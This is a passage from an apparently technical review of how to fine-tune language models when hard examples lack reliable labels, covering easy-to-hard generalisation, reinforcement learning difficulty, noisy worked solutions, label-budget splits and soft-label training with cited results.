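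The size of the gap matters in both studies. Hase and colleagues mostly compared two groups of questions, while Kordi and colleagues could train on the easiest tenth and test on the hardest tenth. Mordig and colleagues' puzzles show the effect of the gap more cleanly, because a computer generated them, so the models can't have memorised the answers in pretraining. In one set, the difficulty is the number of inference steps in an arithmetic word problem. Mordig and colleagues used reinforcement learning on problems with one to five steps, then tested the models on longer ones. Each cell shows accuracy before and after training:

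| Model | 6 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% → 87% | 18% → 71% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70% → 98% | 59% → 95% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 59% → 81% | 41% → 60% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 94% → 95% | 89% → 93% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

The two smallest models improved less as the problems got longer, but no model fell below its zero-shot accuracy. The gap in difficulty can therefore explain why gains shrink, but probably not why some of Kordi and colleagues' models got worse. These puzzles are also well suited to training below a cutoff, since longer problems only repeat the kinds of step found in shorter ones.

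The starting models also differed. Llama 2 70B, which Hase and colleagues used, had to learn from the examples to treat prompts as test questions, whereas Kordi and colleagues' instruction-tuned models could already do this. Those models therefore already had much of the improvement that easy examples gave Llama 2 70B before Kordi and colleagues trained them, which probably explains why some of their gains were close to zero.

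Small bins make individual results unreliable. A tenth of MuSR is about 76 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 11 points. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because bins of fewer than 55 examples showed no consistent pattern. But the gains also faded with distance on MMLU-Pro, where a tenth is about 1,200 questions. Hase and colleagues also got their positive results with only 160 training examples or fewer.

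The two studies also differ in that Kordi and colleagues compare easy training with zero-shot performance, while the SGR compares it with hard training. Suppose an instruction-tuned model gets 40% on the hardest bin zero-shot, and 41% whether it trains on easy or hard examples. Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of one point and call the generalisation weak, but the SGR would be 100%. A developer deciding whether to train at all needs the first comparison, and one deciding whether to pay for hard labels needs the second. Kordi and colleagues' results can't be converted to SGR, because they never trained and tested on the same bin. If easy training lowers the score below zero-shot, it does badly on both comparisons, unless hard training lowers the score just as much.

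The training method is the most likely reason that training made the model worse in the remaining cases. In-context learning can't damage a model, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Hase and colleagues' fine-tuning used only about 12 parameter updates. Kordi and colleagues trained all the parameters for five passes through each bin, or about 750 smaller updates on MMLU-Pro.

Other experiments support this explanation. Mordig and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on easy puzzles sometimes reduced accuracy on hard ones below the zero-shot level, while reinforcement learning on the same puzzles generally improved it. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which failed some questions after supervised fine-tuning that it had previously answered correctly.

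The damage may come more from the style of the solutions than from their difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned on the answers or solutions supplied with MATH, all their models performed much worse than they had zero-shot. Training helped only after they replaced those solutions with correct ones sampled from the Qwen and Llama models. A developer who uses a cutoff could do the same, since examples below the cutoff have reliable answers for checking the sampled solutions.

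The gap in difficulty, the choice of baseline and the amount of fine-tuning could together explain most of the disagreement. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

### How much easy data to use

The best training difficulty also depends on how much data there is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, sorted mathematics problems into seven bands by the length of their worked solutions. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 128,000 problems from a single band. For any amount of data, a middle band worked best, and the best band was harder when there was more data. Models also stopped improving sooner on easy problems than on hard ones.

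To explain this, they use a bound from learning theory. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

$$\text{test loss} \;\lesssim\; \text{training loss} \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{pre}})}{2n}} \;+\; C\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is the largest possible loss. The KL term measures how far fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained state, and the TV term measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems. Hard examples probably require a bigger change to the model, which increases the first square-root term, but more data shrinks it. Easy examples differ more from a hard test, which increases the last term, and more data doesn't change it.

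For a developer with a cutoff, this means adding easy examples helps at first and then stops helping. The bound doesn't show when this happens, because it is only an upper limit. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound doesn't imply that harder data increases the KL term.

In tests on synthetic word problems, fine-tuning on problems with six operations improved accuracy on short problems and reduced it on long ones. Fine-tuning on problems with 14 operations reduced accuracy at every length when there was too little data. Developers should therefore check accuracy at several levels of difficulty, because an average could hide a loss on the hard problems.

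Most of this evidence comes from small models. Liu and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Kordi and colleagues used models with at most 14 billion, far fewer than even an old model like Llama 2 70B. Liu and colleagues found that a stronger starting model could benefit from a wider range of difficulty, so results from small models may not hold for the largest ones.

### Reinforcement learning on easy problems

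Developers train reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, largely with reinforcement learning. Many recent experiments use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and a grader gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. Training makes an attempt more or less likely in proportion to its advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

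If the attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, there is no difference between them for the model to learn from. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of 16 contains both successes and failures with probability $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$. This probability is almost 100% at $p = 50\%$, but only about 15% at $p = 99\%$ or $p = 1\%$. The useful examples below the cutoff are therefore the ones the model still sometimes gets wrong.

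Leaving out the hard problems can even help small models. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, either on all five levels or only on levels 1 to 3. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on the hard levels when it hadn't trained on them, scoring 29.0% instead of 24.9% on level 4 and 14.9% instead of 12.5% on level 5. A random subset of all five levels, the same size as the easy set, gave worse results than the full set, so the advantage didn't come from training on less data. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the two training sets gave almost the same overall accuracy, 46.9% and 47.0%.

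Yadav and colleagues suggest that this result arises because small models solve hard problems so rarely that the rewards are mostly noise. Their reward scheme may have added to the noise by giving extra weight to correct answers on harder problems. Label errors don't explain the result, because the labels in MATH are largely correct. Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse in models above 70 billion parameters.

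There is also evidence that hard problems are better training data. Kordi and colleagues cite an experiment by Pikus and colleagues in which GRPO worked best on the hardest examples. *DeReason* (2026) puts the gains at up to 47% for the hardest tenth of examples and 3–15% for easy ones. *POPE* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on easier problems did not teach a model to find solutions to hard ones through exploration. The model solved fewer hard problems when easier ones were mixed into the hard training set.

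Outside mathematics, *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) found that leaving out hard examples made a translation model worse at using required terms. With the same amount of training data, the model translated 78.7% of terms correctly after training only on easy sentences, and 89.9% after training only on hard ones.

These results contradict Yadav and colleagues less than they seem to. Hard examples are useful when the model sometimes succeeds on them, or when someone supplies a correct solution to imitate. Neither condition is guaranteed above a cutoff. The developer may be giving up useful data, but only where the labels are correct. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data could work better than training on hard data when the hard labels were wrong twice as often or cost twice as much.

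Training on examples with a wide range of difficulty below the cutoff seems sensible. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a method in which a model writes its own solutions and learns from a teacher model's predictions for them. Models trained only on school word problems, or only on extremely hard problems, generally did worse than models trained on a mixture.

### The same task in a different form

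Hard problems may also look different from easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) separates this difference in appearance from difficulty using planning tasks. In one, mowing the lawn involves fetching the mower (5 minutes), checking the fuel (5), checking the parts (15), starting the mower (5) and mowing (60). The two checks can happen at the same time, so the shortest possible time is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes. The paper presents each task in three forms: ordinary language, a graph showing which steps must come before others, and a Python program with its input. All three require finding the longest path through the steps.

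One study trained Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 802 tasks whose graphs had at most 14 nodes and edges in total, then tested them on larger graphs in the same form. Reinforcement learning helped most. Fine-tuning on worked solutions, whether from a stronger model or from the model itself, also helped, but fine-tuning on answers without reasoning did not.

Learning hardly carried over from one form to another, even when the researchers trained on tasks of every size. Models that had learned to solve the graph or code version improved little on the ordinary-language version, and some got worse. After training on graphs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model often added up the times of all the steps in an ordinary-language task, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn.

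Some practice in the new form helped a lot. After 40 training steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language, the small model solved 78.2% of the ordinary-language tasks, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on ordinary language alone. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found something similar for contexts that were rare in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped little when at most 1% of its problems came from the rare context, but it clearly helped when the share was 10% or more.

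A developer should therefore choose easy examples that resemble the hard problems in everything except difficulty. If the model will have to write research proofs, easy proofs are probably better training data than multiple-choice questions about advanced mathematics, even if the questions are closer in subject.

### What easy examples can teach

Easy examples can show the model which task it is doing, what form the answer should take and how to approach the problem. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics contest. The original model got medium problems right in about 10% of its attempts. After training on 500 to 1,000 long solutions, it got them right in about 90%. The area of mathematics the solutions came from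 made no difference, so the model was probably learning to reason at length and check its work, using mathematics it already knew.

Easy examples can also make familiar steps more reliable, which matters more as problems get longer. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it solves the whole problem 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it solves the problem 67% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. This is a likely reason for the large gains on Mordig and colleagues' longer puzzles. Self-training can extend the gains to even longer problems by training the model on its own solutions to problems above the cutoff, but then the training data is no longer limited to easy examples.

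Sun and colleagues also found that accuracy on hard AIME problems levelled off at about 65%, even with far more training data, and that the models of the time consistently failed the few problems that needed an unusual idea. Later models have gone far beyond AIME, as their results on First Proof show, so these were limits of that training and not of language models in general.

Combining skills is harder to learn than using them separately. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested small models on synthetic tasks that combine basic operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably, but reinforcement learning didn't help them because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After a modest amount of training on combined operations, reinforcement learning began to work. In *Select and Improve* (2026), supervised training on two-part problems likewise allowed reinforcement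 learning to improve a model on problems with three to five parts. The reinforcement learning stage used those harder problems, so training only on examples below the cutoff might achieve less. Even so, the easy examples need to include some that combine skills.

If a fact or a kind of step appears only above the cutoff, easy data can't supply it, so the model must have learned it in pretraining. Qu suggests checking for gaps like this before training, by testing the model on each required skill separately and sampling many attempts at complete problems:

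- If some complete attempts succeed, training on easy examples may make success more frequent.
- If the model has all the skills but never succeeds, the developer should add easy problems that combine them.
- If a skill is missing, the developer needs another source for it, such as a textbook or a small set of carefully checked hard examples.

The check requires knowing which skills the hard problem needs, and for a problem that nobody has solved, the developer can only guess. A model may also fail a test of a skill it has because the question was badly worded.

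## Training on hard examples with many wrong labels

A developer can keep the examples above the cutoff and train on them with whatever labels are available. The model then trains on problems of the right difficulty, but it also learns from some wrong answers. Whether hard data with poor labels is better than easy data with clean ones depends mainly on the kind of label. If each label is a short answer, such as a multiple-choice option, clean easy data is usually better. If each label is a long worked solution, hard data can be better even when most of the final answers are wrong, provided that most of the steps are right.

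### How often experts are wrong

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who have or are pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answer 65% of GPQA's graduate-level science questions correctly. This rises to 74% after excluding questions that the experts later identified as flawed. Labels from a single expert would therefore be wrong 26–35% of the time. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had web access and spent over half an hour per question on average.

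Published answer keys also contain many errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions for testing AI systems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites an estimate that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. A developer who buys labels for questions this hard should expect roughly 15–35% of them to be wrong.

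### When labels are short answers

Hase and colleagues ran two experiments, one in which labels for hard examples cost more than labels for easy ones, and one in which labels for hard examples were wrong more often. In both, they trained linear probes on Llama 2 70B and measured accuracy on hard questions.

In the cost experiment, a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one. The training sets contained between 10 and 320 examples. For the same money, easy data gave higher accuracy more often than not. The researchers chose the two-to-one ratio because their part of MMLU has 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones. Question counts don't measure labelling costs, so the true ratio could be quite different, and a specialist's time often costs far more than twice a teacher's.

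In the noise experiment on MMLU, hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data gave better results than training on hard data once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones. Experts answer more than 20% of GPQA questions incorrectly.

Both results make sense given the high SGR on MMLU. If easy and hard data work almost equally well when both are clean and cost the same, hard data becomes the worse choice once it is slightly more expensive or less accurate. On a task where hard data has a clear advantage, the developer could probably tolerate more errors before switching to easy data. The noise experiment varied only how often labels were wrong, so it provides little evidence about systematic errors, which are likely to do more damage at the same rate.

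### When labels are worked solutions

*Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) found the opposite for long mathematics solutions. It compared training on complete hard problems, mostly at the level of high-school competitions and college entrance exams, with training on easier subtasks cut from the same problems. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each problem and its correct solution into two or three subtasks. For example, one hard problem requires a formula for each of two number sequences, then the sum of a third sequence built from them. One of its subtasks gives the first term and common difference of the first sequence and requires only that sequence's formula.

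After filtering, they had 42,274 hard problems and 67,328 subtasks, whose solutions averaged about 13 and six steps respectively. To simulate unreliable labellers, they replaced a share of the correct solutions with wrong ones written by language models, varying that share from 0% to 100% in ten-point increments. They trained Llama-3-8B, which they had already fine-tuned on about 164,000 easier problems.

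Training on hard problems gave better results than training on subtasks in all five tests. Training on hard solutions with 90% wrong final answers beat training on subtask solutions with 10% wrong by about 11 points on MATH, and by 17 points on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. As the error rate ranged from 0% to 100%, accuracy on MATH varied by only 4.6 points for hard problems and 9.4 points for subtasks.

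Three details weaken this result. He and colleagues checked 60 of the supposedly wrong hard solutions by hand, and six failed the check, mostly because they were correct. The true error rate in the "90%" set was therefore probably a little over 80%. The hard set also contained more reasoning, about 550,000 steps compared with 400,000 for the subtasks. Finally, GPT-4o-mini was given the correct solution when it wrote the subtasks. A developer without correct solutions to the hard problems would have to get easy examples elsewhere, and complete easy problems might work better or worse than these subtasks.

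### Wrong answers and wrong steps

A solution can have a wrong final answer and still be mostly correct. If a 13-step solution gives 7 × 8 as 54 in the fourth step and has no other mistakes, its final answer is wrong but 12 of its 13 steps are sound. He et al. count a step as wrong only if it is illogical or irrelevant to the steps before it, so a step that follows correctly from an earlier wrong number doesn't count as wrong.

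To find out whether wrong steps matter more than wrong answers, they had four other models solve the same hard problems and trained Llama-3-8B on each model's solutions. They compared the results with those of training on GPT-4o-mini solutions that had a similar share of wrong answers. They also read 60 wrong solutions from each model and counted the wrong steps. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the two columns before it, on the assumption that solutions with correct answers have no wrong steps.

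| Model that wrote the solutions | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps in wrong solutions | Wrong steps overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 11.7% | 11% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.7% | 30.2% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.5% | 34.7% | 31% |
| Command-R, August 2024 | 87.7% | 40.0% | 35% |
| Command-R, March 2024 | 91.3% | 62.6% | 57% |

Wrong solutions to hard problems aren't always better training data than solutions to easy ones. Training on solutions from the March version of Cohere's Command-R gave worse results than training on the subtasks on four of the five tests. Training on the August version's solutions gave 32.8% on MATH, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o-mini's, although slightly fewer of Command-R's answers were wrong. Llama-3-70B's solutions, about 18% of which had correct answers, were also worse training data than a set of GPT-4o-mini solutions with no correct answers.

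This is likely because fine-tuning makes every step of a solution more probable, not just the last line. A typical wrong solution from GPT-4o-mini contains one or two bad steps and 11 or 12 good ones, while a typical one from the March version of Command-R contains more bad steps than good. The models may also differ in style and in how clearly they explain their steps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong steps.

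Wrong steps also can't explain why training on hard problems works better than training on subtasks. Wrong subtask solutions had about 1.1 wrong steps out of six. When 90% of the hard answers and 10% of the subtask answers were wrong, roughly 9% of the steps in the hard set were wrong, against 2% in the subtask set, yet training on the hard set still gave better results. Complete problems must have some other advantage, probably that they show the model how to combine steps into a full solution, which it can't learn from subtasks.

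### Mixing hard and easy data

He and colleagues also trained on hard problems and subtasks together. When 50% of the hard solutions were wrong, adding subtasks with 10% wrong answers raised the average over the five tests from 35.4% to 36.0%. Doubling the passes through the hard data instead of adding subtasks lowered the average to 33.0%, and adding reworded copies of the hard problems lowered it to 34.6%, so the gain from subtasks didn't come simply from training for longer. When 20% of the hard answers were wrong, adding fully correct subtasks raised the average from 32.9% to 35.2%.

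These gains are small enough to be partly chance. On MATH, the first is four questions out of 500. Training on hard data alone also scored 2.5 points higher with 50% wrong answers than with 20%, and the extra errors are unlikely to have helped.

Adding subtasks did not make up for poor solutions to the hard problems. With subtasks added, training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions gave 46.8% on MATH, compared with 31.2% for Llama-3-70B's and 24.6% for those from the March version of Command-R. The 11-point gap reported earlier implies that the subtasks alone gave about 34%, so a developer with solutions from Llama-3-70B or Command-R would have done better to discard the hard data and train only on the subtasks.

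### Why both studies can be right

A wrong multiple-choice label is a single letter with no correct information about the question, so training on it only pushes the model towards a wrong answer. A wrong 13-step solution may push the model towards 12 good steps and one bad one. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, 20% of the labels were wrong, so 20% of what the model trained on was wrong. He and colleagues' hard data had wrong answers 90% of the time, but only about 10% of its content was wrong, which makes it the cleaner of the two by this measure.

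The models and the amounts of data also differed. Llama 2 70B could already answer many of the questions, so the examples mainly had to elicit that knowledge, which easy examples do well. Llama-3-8B was much smaller and trained on tens of thousands of solutions, so it had more to learn from complete hard problems. Random errors are also more likely to cancel out in a larger dataset. Testing both kinds of label on the same problems would show how much each difference contributes, but neither study did this.

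### Later studies of incorrect solutions

Since 2025, several groups have fine-tuned models on incorrect solutions, and most have found that these help more than one might expect. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) varied the severity of the errors while using Gemma-2-27B to write all the solutions. They had it write some completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which scored 12% on MATH zero-shot.

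| Training solutions | Best accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 23% |
| Ordinary mistakes, all final answers wrong | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |
| Written by people, all correct | 17% |

Training on solutions with ordinary mistakes gave 19% and training on completely flawed ones gave 8%, although every final answer in both sets was wrong. One model wrote both sets, so this comparison is better evidence that wrong steps matter than the one between different models.

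Models trained on the human-written solutions did worse than those trained on the ordinary wrong ones, even though the human solutions were correct. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to style, because models learn more easily from text that resembles their own output. When they had Gemma-2-27B reword the human solutions, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. Kordi and colleagues' trouble with the solutions supplied with MATH, described in the previous section, probably has the same cause. Studies that compare model-written wrong solutions with human-written correct ones may therefore understate the harm errors do.

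A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct steps either. Chandra and colleagues examined ten of Gemma's solutions with correct answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed. One problem was to count the four-course programmes a student can choose from six courses if the programme must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. Gemma counted the same three programmes three times, missed the other six, and got the correct answer of nine.

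Larger models that learn to write long solutions seem especially tolerant of errors. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 long solutions written by a reasoning model. Its average score on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3% with correct solutions and to 63.1% with wrong ones, so the wrong solutions gave about two-thirds of the improvement that correct ones did. Replacing half of the digits in the correct solutions with random ones still raised the average to 64.2%, although replacing all of them lowered it to 2.7%. Shuffling all the steps removed the improvement, which suggests that the order of the reasoning mattered more in this experiment than whether each number was right.

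Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) needed even less data in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. Fifty wrong solutions were about as effective as 50 correct ones at getting a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length. Fifty human-written solutions were less effective, even after several rounds of revision. The model can hardly learn much new mathematics from 50 solutions, so the training probably elicits abilities it already has. If the examples only need to show how to approach a problem, mistakes in them do little harm.

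Correctness matters more when a task requires an exact sequence of operations that the model can't already produce. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. All three of Chandra and colleagues' small models scored 0% on it zero-shot. Training on correct solutions raised their scores to 34–38%, but training on wrong ones raised them only to 16–21%. Wrong solutions can also make training less effective outside mathematics. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained a model on written reasoning about reading-comprehension questions, then tested it for social bias. Training only on reasoning with correct answers worked best, followed by training on the full set, then training only on reasoning with wrong answers.

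Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, report the most favourable results for wrong solutions. They trained five models on mathematics solutions with either correct or wrong answers. On mathematics tests, neither kind of training was consistently better. On general knowledge and reasoning tests, models trained on wrong solutions scored 10 to 15 points higher. However, when Tian and colleagues had a language model classify the errors, it put 71% of the wrong mathematics solutions in a category called "evaluation system". The name suggests a problem with how the answers were checked, and if so, many of these solutions may have been sound. When they used MMLU questions instead, the share was only 23%. In that experiment, the four Qwen models scored 2 to 5 points higher on general knowledge and reasoning, the same kind of task as the training data, when trained on correct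 solutions.

Most of these studies score only final answers, so they can miss flaws in the model's reasoning. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired correct final answers with incorrect intermediate steps. Models trained on these pairs gave the most accurate final answers in one of its tests, but their intermediate steps were worse. Final-answer accuracy therefore understates the risk of training on wrong steps when people will rely on the reasoning as well as the answer, as with a proof or a diagnosis.

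### Splitting a budget

A developer can also buy a few reliable labels for hard examples and many unreliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide the money. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, with a good label costing $1 and a weak one $0.10. The dollars are notional, and only the ratio matters. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the weak labels. Llama-3-8B trained first on the weak labels and then on good labels for different questions. The best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

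| Regime | Budget | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity-dominant | Up to $64 | Only weak labels |
| Mixed | $256 to just under $1,024 | Many weak labels and some good ones |
| Quality-dominant | $1,024 or more | Only good labels |

With a very small budget, the developer can't buy enough good labels to train the model properly, and ten times as many weak ones are more useful. As the budget grows, the model learns nearly all it can from weak labels, and each further dollar is better spent on good ones. Once the developer can afford enough good labels to complete the training, the weak ones add nothing. These boundaries are approximate, and on three of the tests the best mixture at $1,025 still included 30% weak labels, although they accounted for only about 4% of the money.

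Suppose a panel of experts charges $200 for a reliable label, a single annotator charges $20 for an unreliable one, and the developer has $50,000. The price ratio is again ten to one, and the budget would buy 250 reliable labels, about as many as the $257 budget that Mallen and Belrose tested. In their experiments, the best accuracy at that budget, 77%, came from a mixture with about 90% unreliable labels.

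| Plan | Weak labels | Good labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only weak | 2,500 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Only good | 0 | 250 | $50,000 |
| Mixed | 1,180 | 132 | $23,600 + $26,400 |

The mixed plan spends roughly half the money on each kind of label. The developer trains on the weak labels until accuracy on a held-out portion stops improving, then continues with the good ones. The developer has to hold out some of the 132 good labels to check accuracy during the second stage, and needs still more for a final test. With $200,000, the same calculation would give about 960 good labels and 410 weak ones.

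Two refinements helped in some cases. Putting two solved examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%. At $257, buying good labels for the questions on which the model was least certain after the first stage raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. The experts can label these questions only after the first stage of training has finished.

Stronger models need fewer labels, so weak labels stop being useful at smaller budgets. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a yes-or-no version of MMLU with ten good labels, the smallest number OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for it. Current models are far more capable, so a few dozen reliable labels may be enough for questions they can already answer. That is less likely for tasks with long outputs or skills the model lacks, and these experiments covered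 neither.

### Choosing between easy and hard labels

Taken together, the experiments suggest the following rule:

1. Have reliable experts check a sample of the hard labels. For short answers, count the wrong ones. For worked solutions, count the wrong steps.
2. If the labels are short answers, buy easy ones when at least 20% of the hard labels are wrong and the easy ones are wrong no more than half as often, or when hard labels cost at least twice as much. If hard labels are nearly as clean and cheap, buy those, since they match the target.
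3. If the labels are worked solutions, include the hard ones when about 10% of all steps are wrong, and leave them out when 25% or more are. In between, train a copy of the model on each kind and compare them on a few hundred hard problems with reliable answers.
4. If the budget stretches to a few hundred reliable hard labels, buy some and train on them last.
5. If the errors follow a pattern, leave out the affected examples whatever the error rate, unless someone can correct them.

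The figures in the third step are only a starting point, because they come from a single 8-billion-parameter model and from school-level mathematics. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model might tolerate more errors. The figures in the second step also come from one model, and the rule for error rates comes from one dataset.

Counting wrong steps also treats all steps as equally important. In hard problems, often one step is hard and the rest are routine, and the AI solutions to First Proof tended to skimp on the hard step. A solution with 12 correct routine steps and a mistake in the hard one has an error rate of only 8%, but it can't teach the model how to do the hard step. The person checking the sample should mark the hard step in each solution and record separately how often it is wrong.

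The rule applies to supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a wrong reference answer causes the grader to reward wrong solutions. If the grader uses only the last line of the reference solution, sound reasoning in the earlier lines doesn't prevent this.

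## Soft labels for examples whose answer is uncertain

If one labeller is certain that the answer is A and another is only 70% sure, both write "A", and training treats the two labels alike. A soft label records how sure the labeller is by giving each possible answer a probability, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. This requires a short list of possible answers. Nobody can assign a probability to every possible proof, but a referee can be 70% sure that a particular proof is correct.

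### The loss and its gradient

Before a model chooses among $K$ answers, it computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If the soft label is $q$, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k q_k z_k,$$

and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_z L = \mathrm{softmax}(z) - q.$$

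Training moves the logits against the gradient, so it raises the logit of any answer whose probability is below the target, lowers the logit of any answer above it, and stops when $p = q$. A hard label for A is the special case $q = (1, 0)$, for which training keeps raising the probability of A towards 1.

This table gives the gradients on the two logits for $q = (0.7, 0.3)$ and for each hard label:

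| Model's prediction | Soft label (0.7, 0.3) | Hard label A | Hard label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0, 0) | (−0.3, 0.3) | (0.7, −0.7) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, −0.2) | (−0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.9) |

Suppose the developer instead draws a hard label at random each time, choosing A with probability 0.7. In the first row, the average gradient on A's logit is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.2, the same as with the soft label, and the other rows match too. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove this for any number of answers and show that random drawing adds a covariance of $\mathrm{Diag}(q) - qq^\top$. Here, the gradient on each logit has a variance of 0.21, or a standard deviation of 0.46, which is more than twice the size of the average gradient in the first row. The soft label removes this scatter,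 but enough random draws would reveal the same information.

The equivalence depends on drawing a new label each time. A developer usually has one fixed label per example, which a large model can memorise. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained an image classifier on pictures each labelled by about 50 people, and measured its loss against the vote shares. The loss was 0.503 when they redrew the labels on every pass through the data, 0.669 when they kept each draw for 50 passes, and 0.510 when they used soft labels.

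A little randomness in the labels may help. When each image had only 5 to 50 votes, randomly drawn labels gave a slightly lower loss than soft labels, probably because a few votes are a poor estimate of what most people would say. Each comparison used only five runs, so the advantage is uncertain.

### Where the probabilities come from

The same number can mean different things depending on its source:

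| Source | What 0.7 for answer A means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several annotators | 70% of them chose A | The share of votes isn't the probability that A is right |
| A teacher model | The teacher gives A a probability of 70% | The student copies the teacher's mistakes |
| Label smoothing | The label is A, and the developer softened every label equally | Clear and doubtful examples look the same |
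| Stated confidence | The labeller reports being 70% sure | People judge their own confidence poorly |

The best-known set of annotator votes is CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 votes on 10,000 small images in ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck. They trained eight kinds of image classifier on the vote shares and compared them with copies trained on single labels. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on images similar to the training images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a much less similar set, where zebras counted as horses. The loss on that less similar set fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Models trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Most of the disagreement between annotators was over about 30% of the images,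 so a developer could save money by buying extra votes only where the first few annotators disagree.

Extra votes also correct mistakes in the original labels, which can make soft labels look more useful than they are. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separates this correction from the effect of soft labels themselves, using handwritten digits. The researchers collected about six judgements per image, then trained models on either the soft labels or the majority answers from those same judgements. On the digits that people disagreed about, LeNet, a small neural network, reached about 74% accuracy with soft labels and 70% with majority answers. The researchers consider better calibration on difficult digits a larger benefit than the gain in accuracy.

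In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that the probabilities of wrong answers are informative too. A classifier might very occasionally mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less often for a carrot. These probabilities are often too small to affect the loss, so distillation divides the teacher's logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at $T = 1$, and 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20 at $T = 4$. The student trains at the same temperature and uses $T = 1$ after training.

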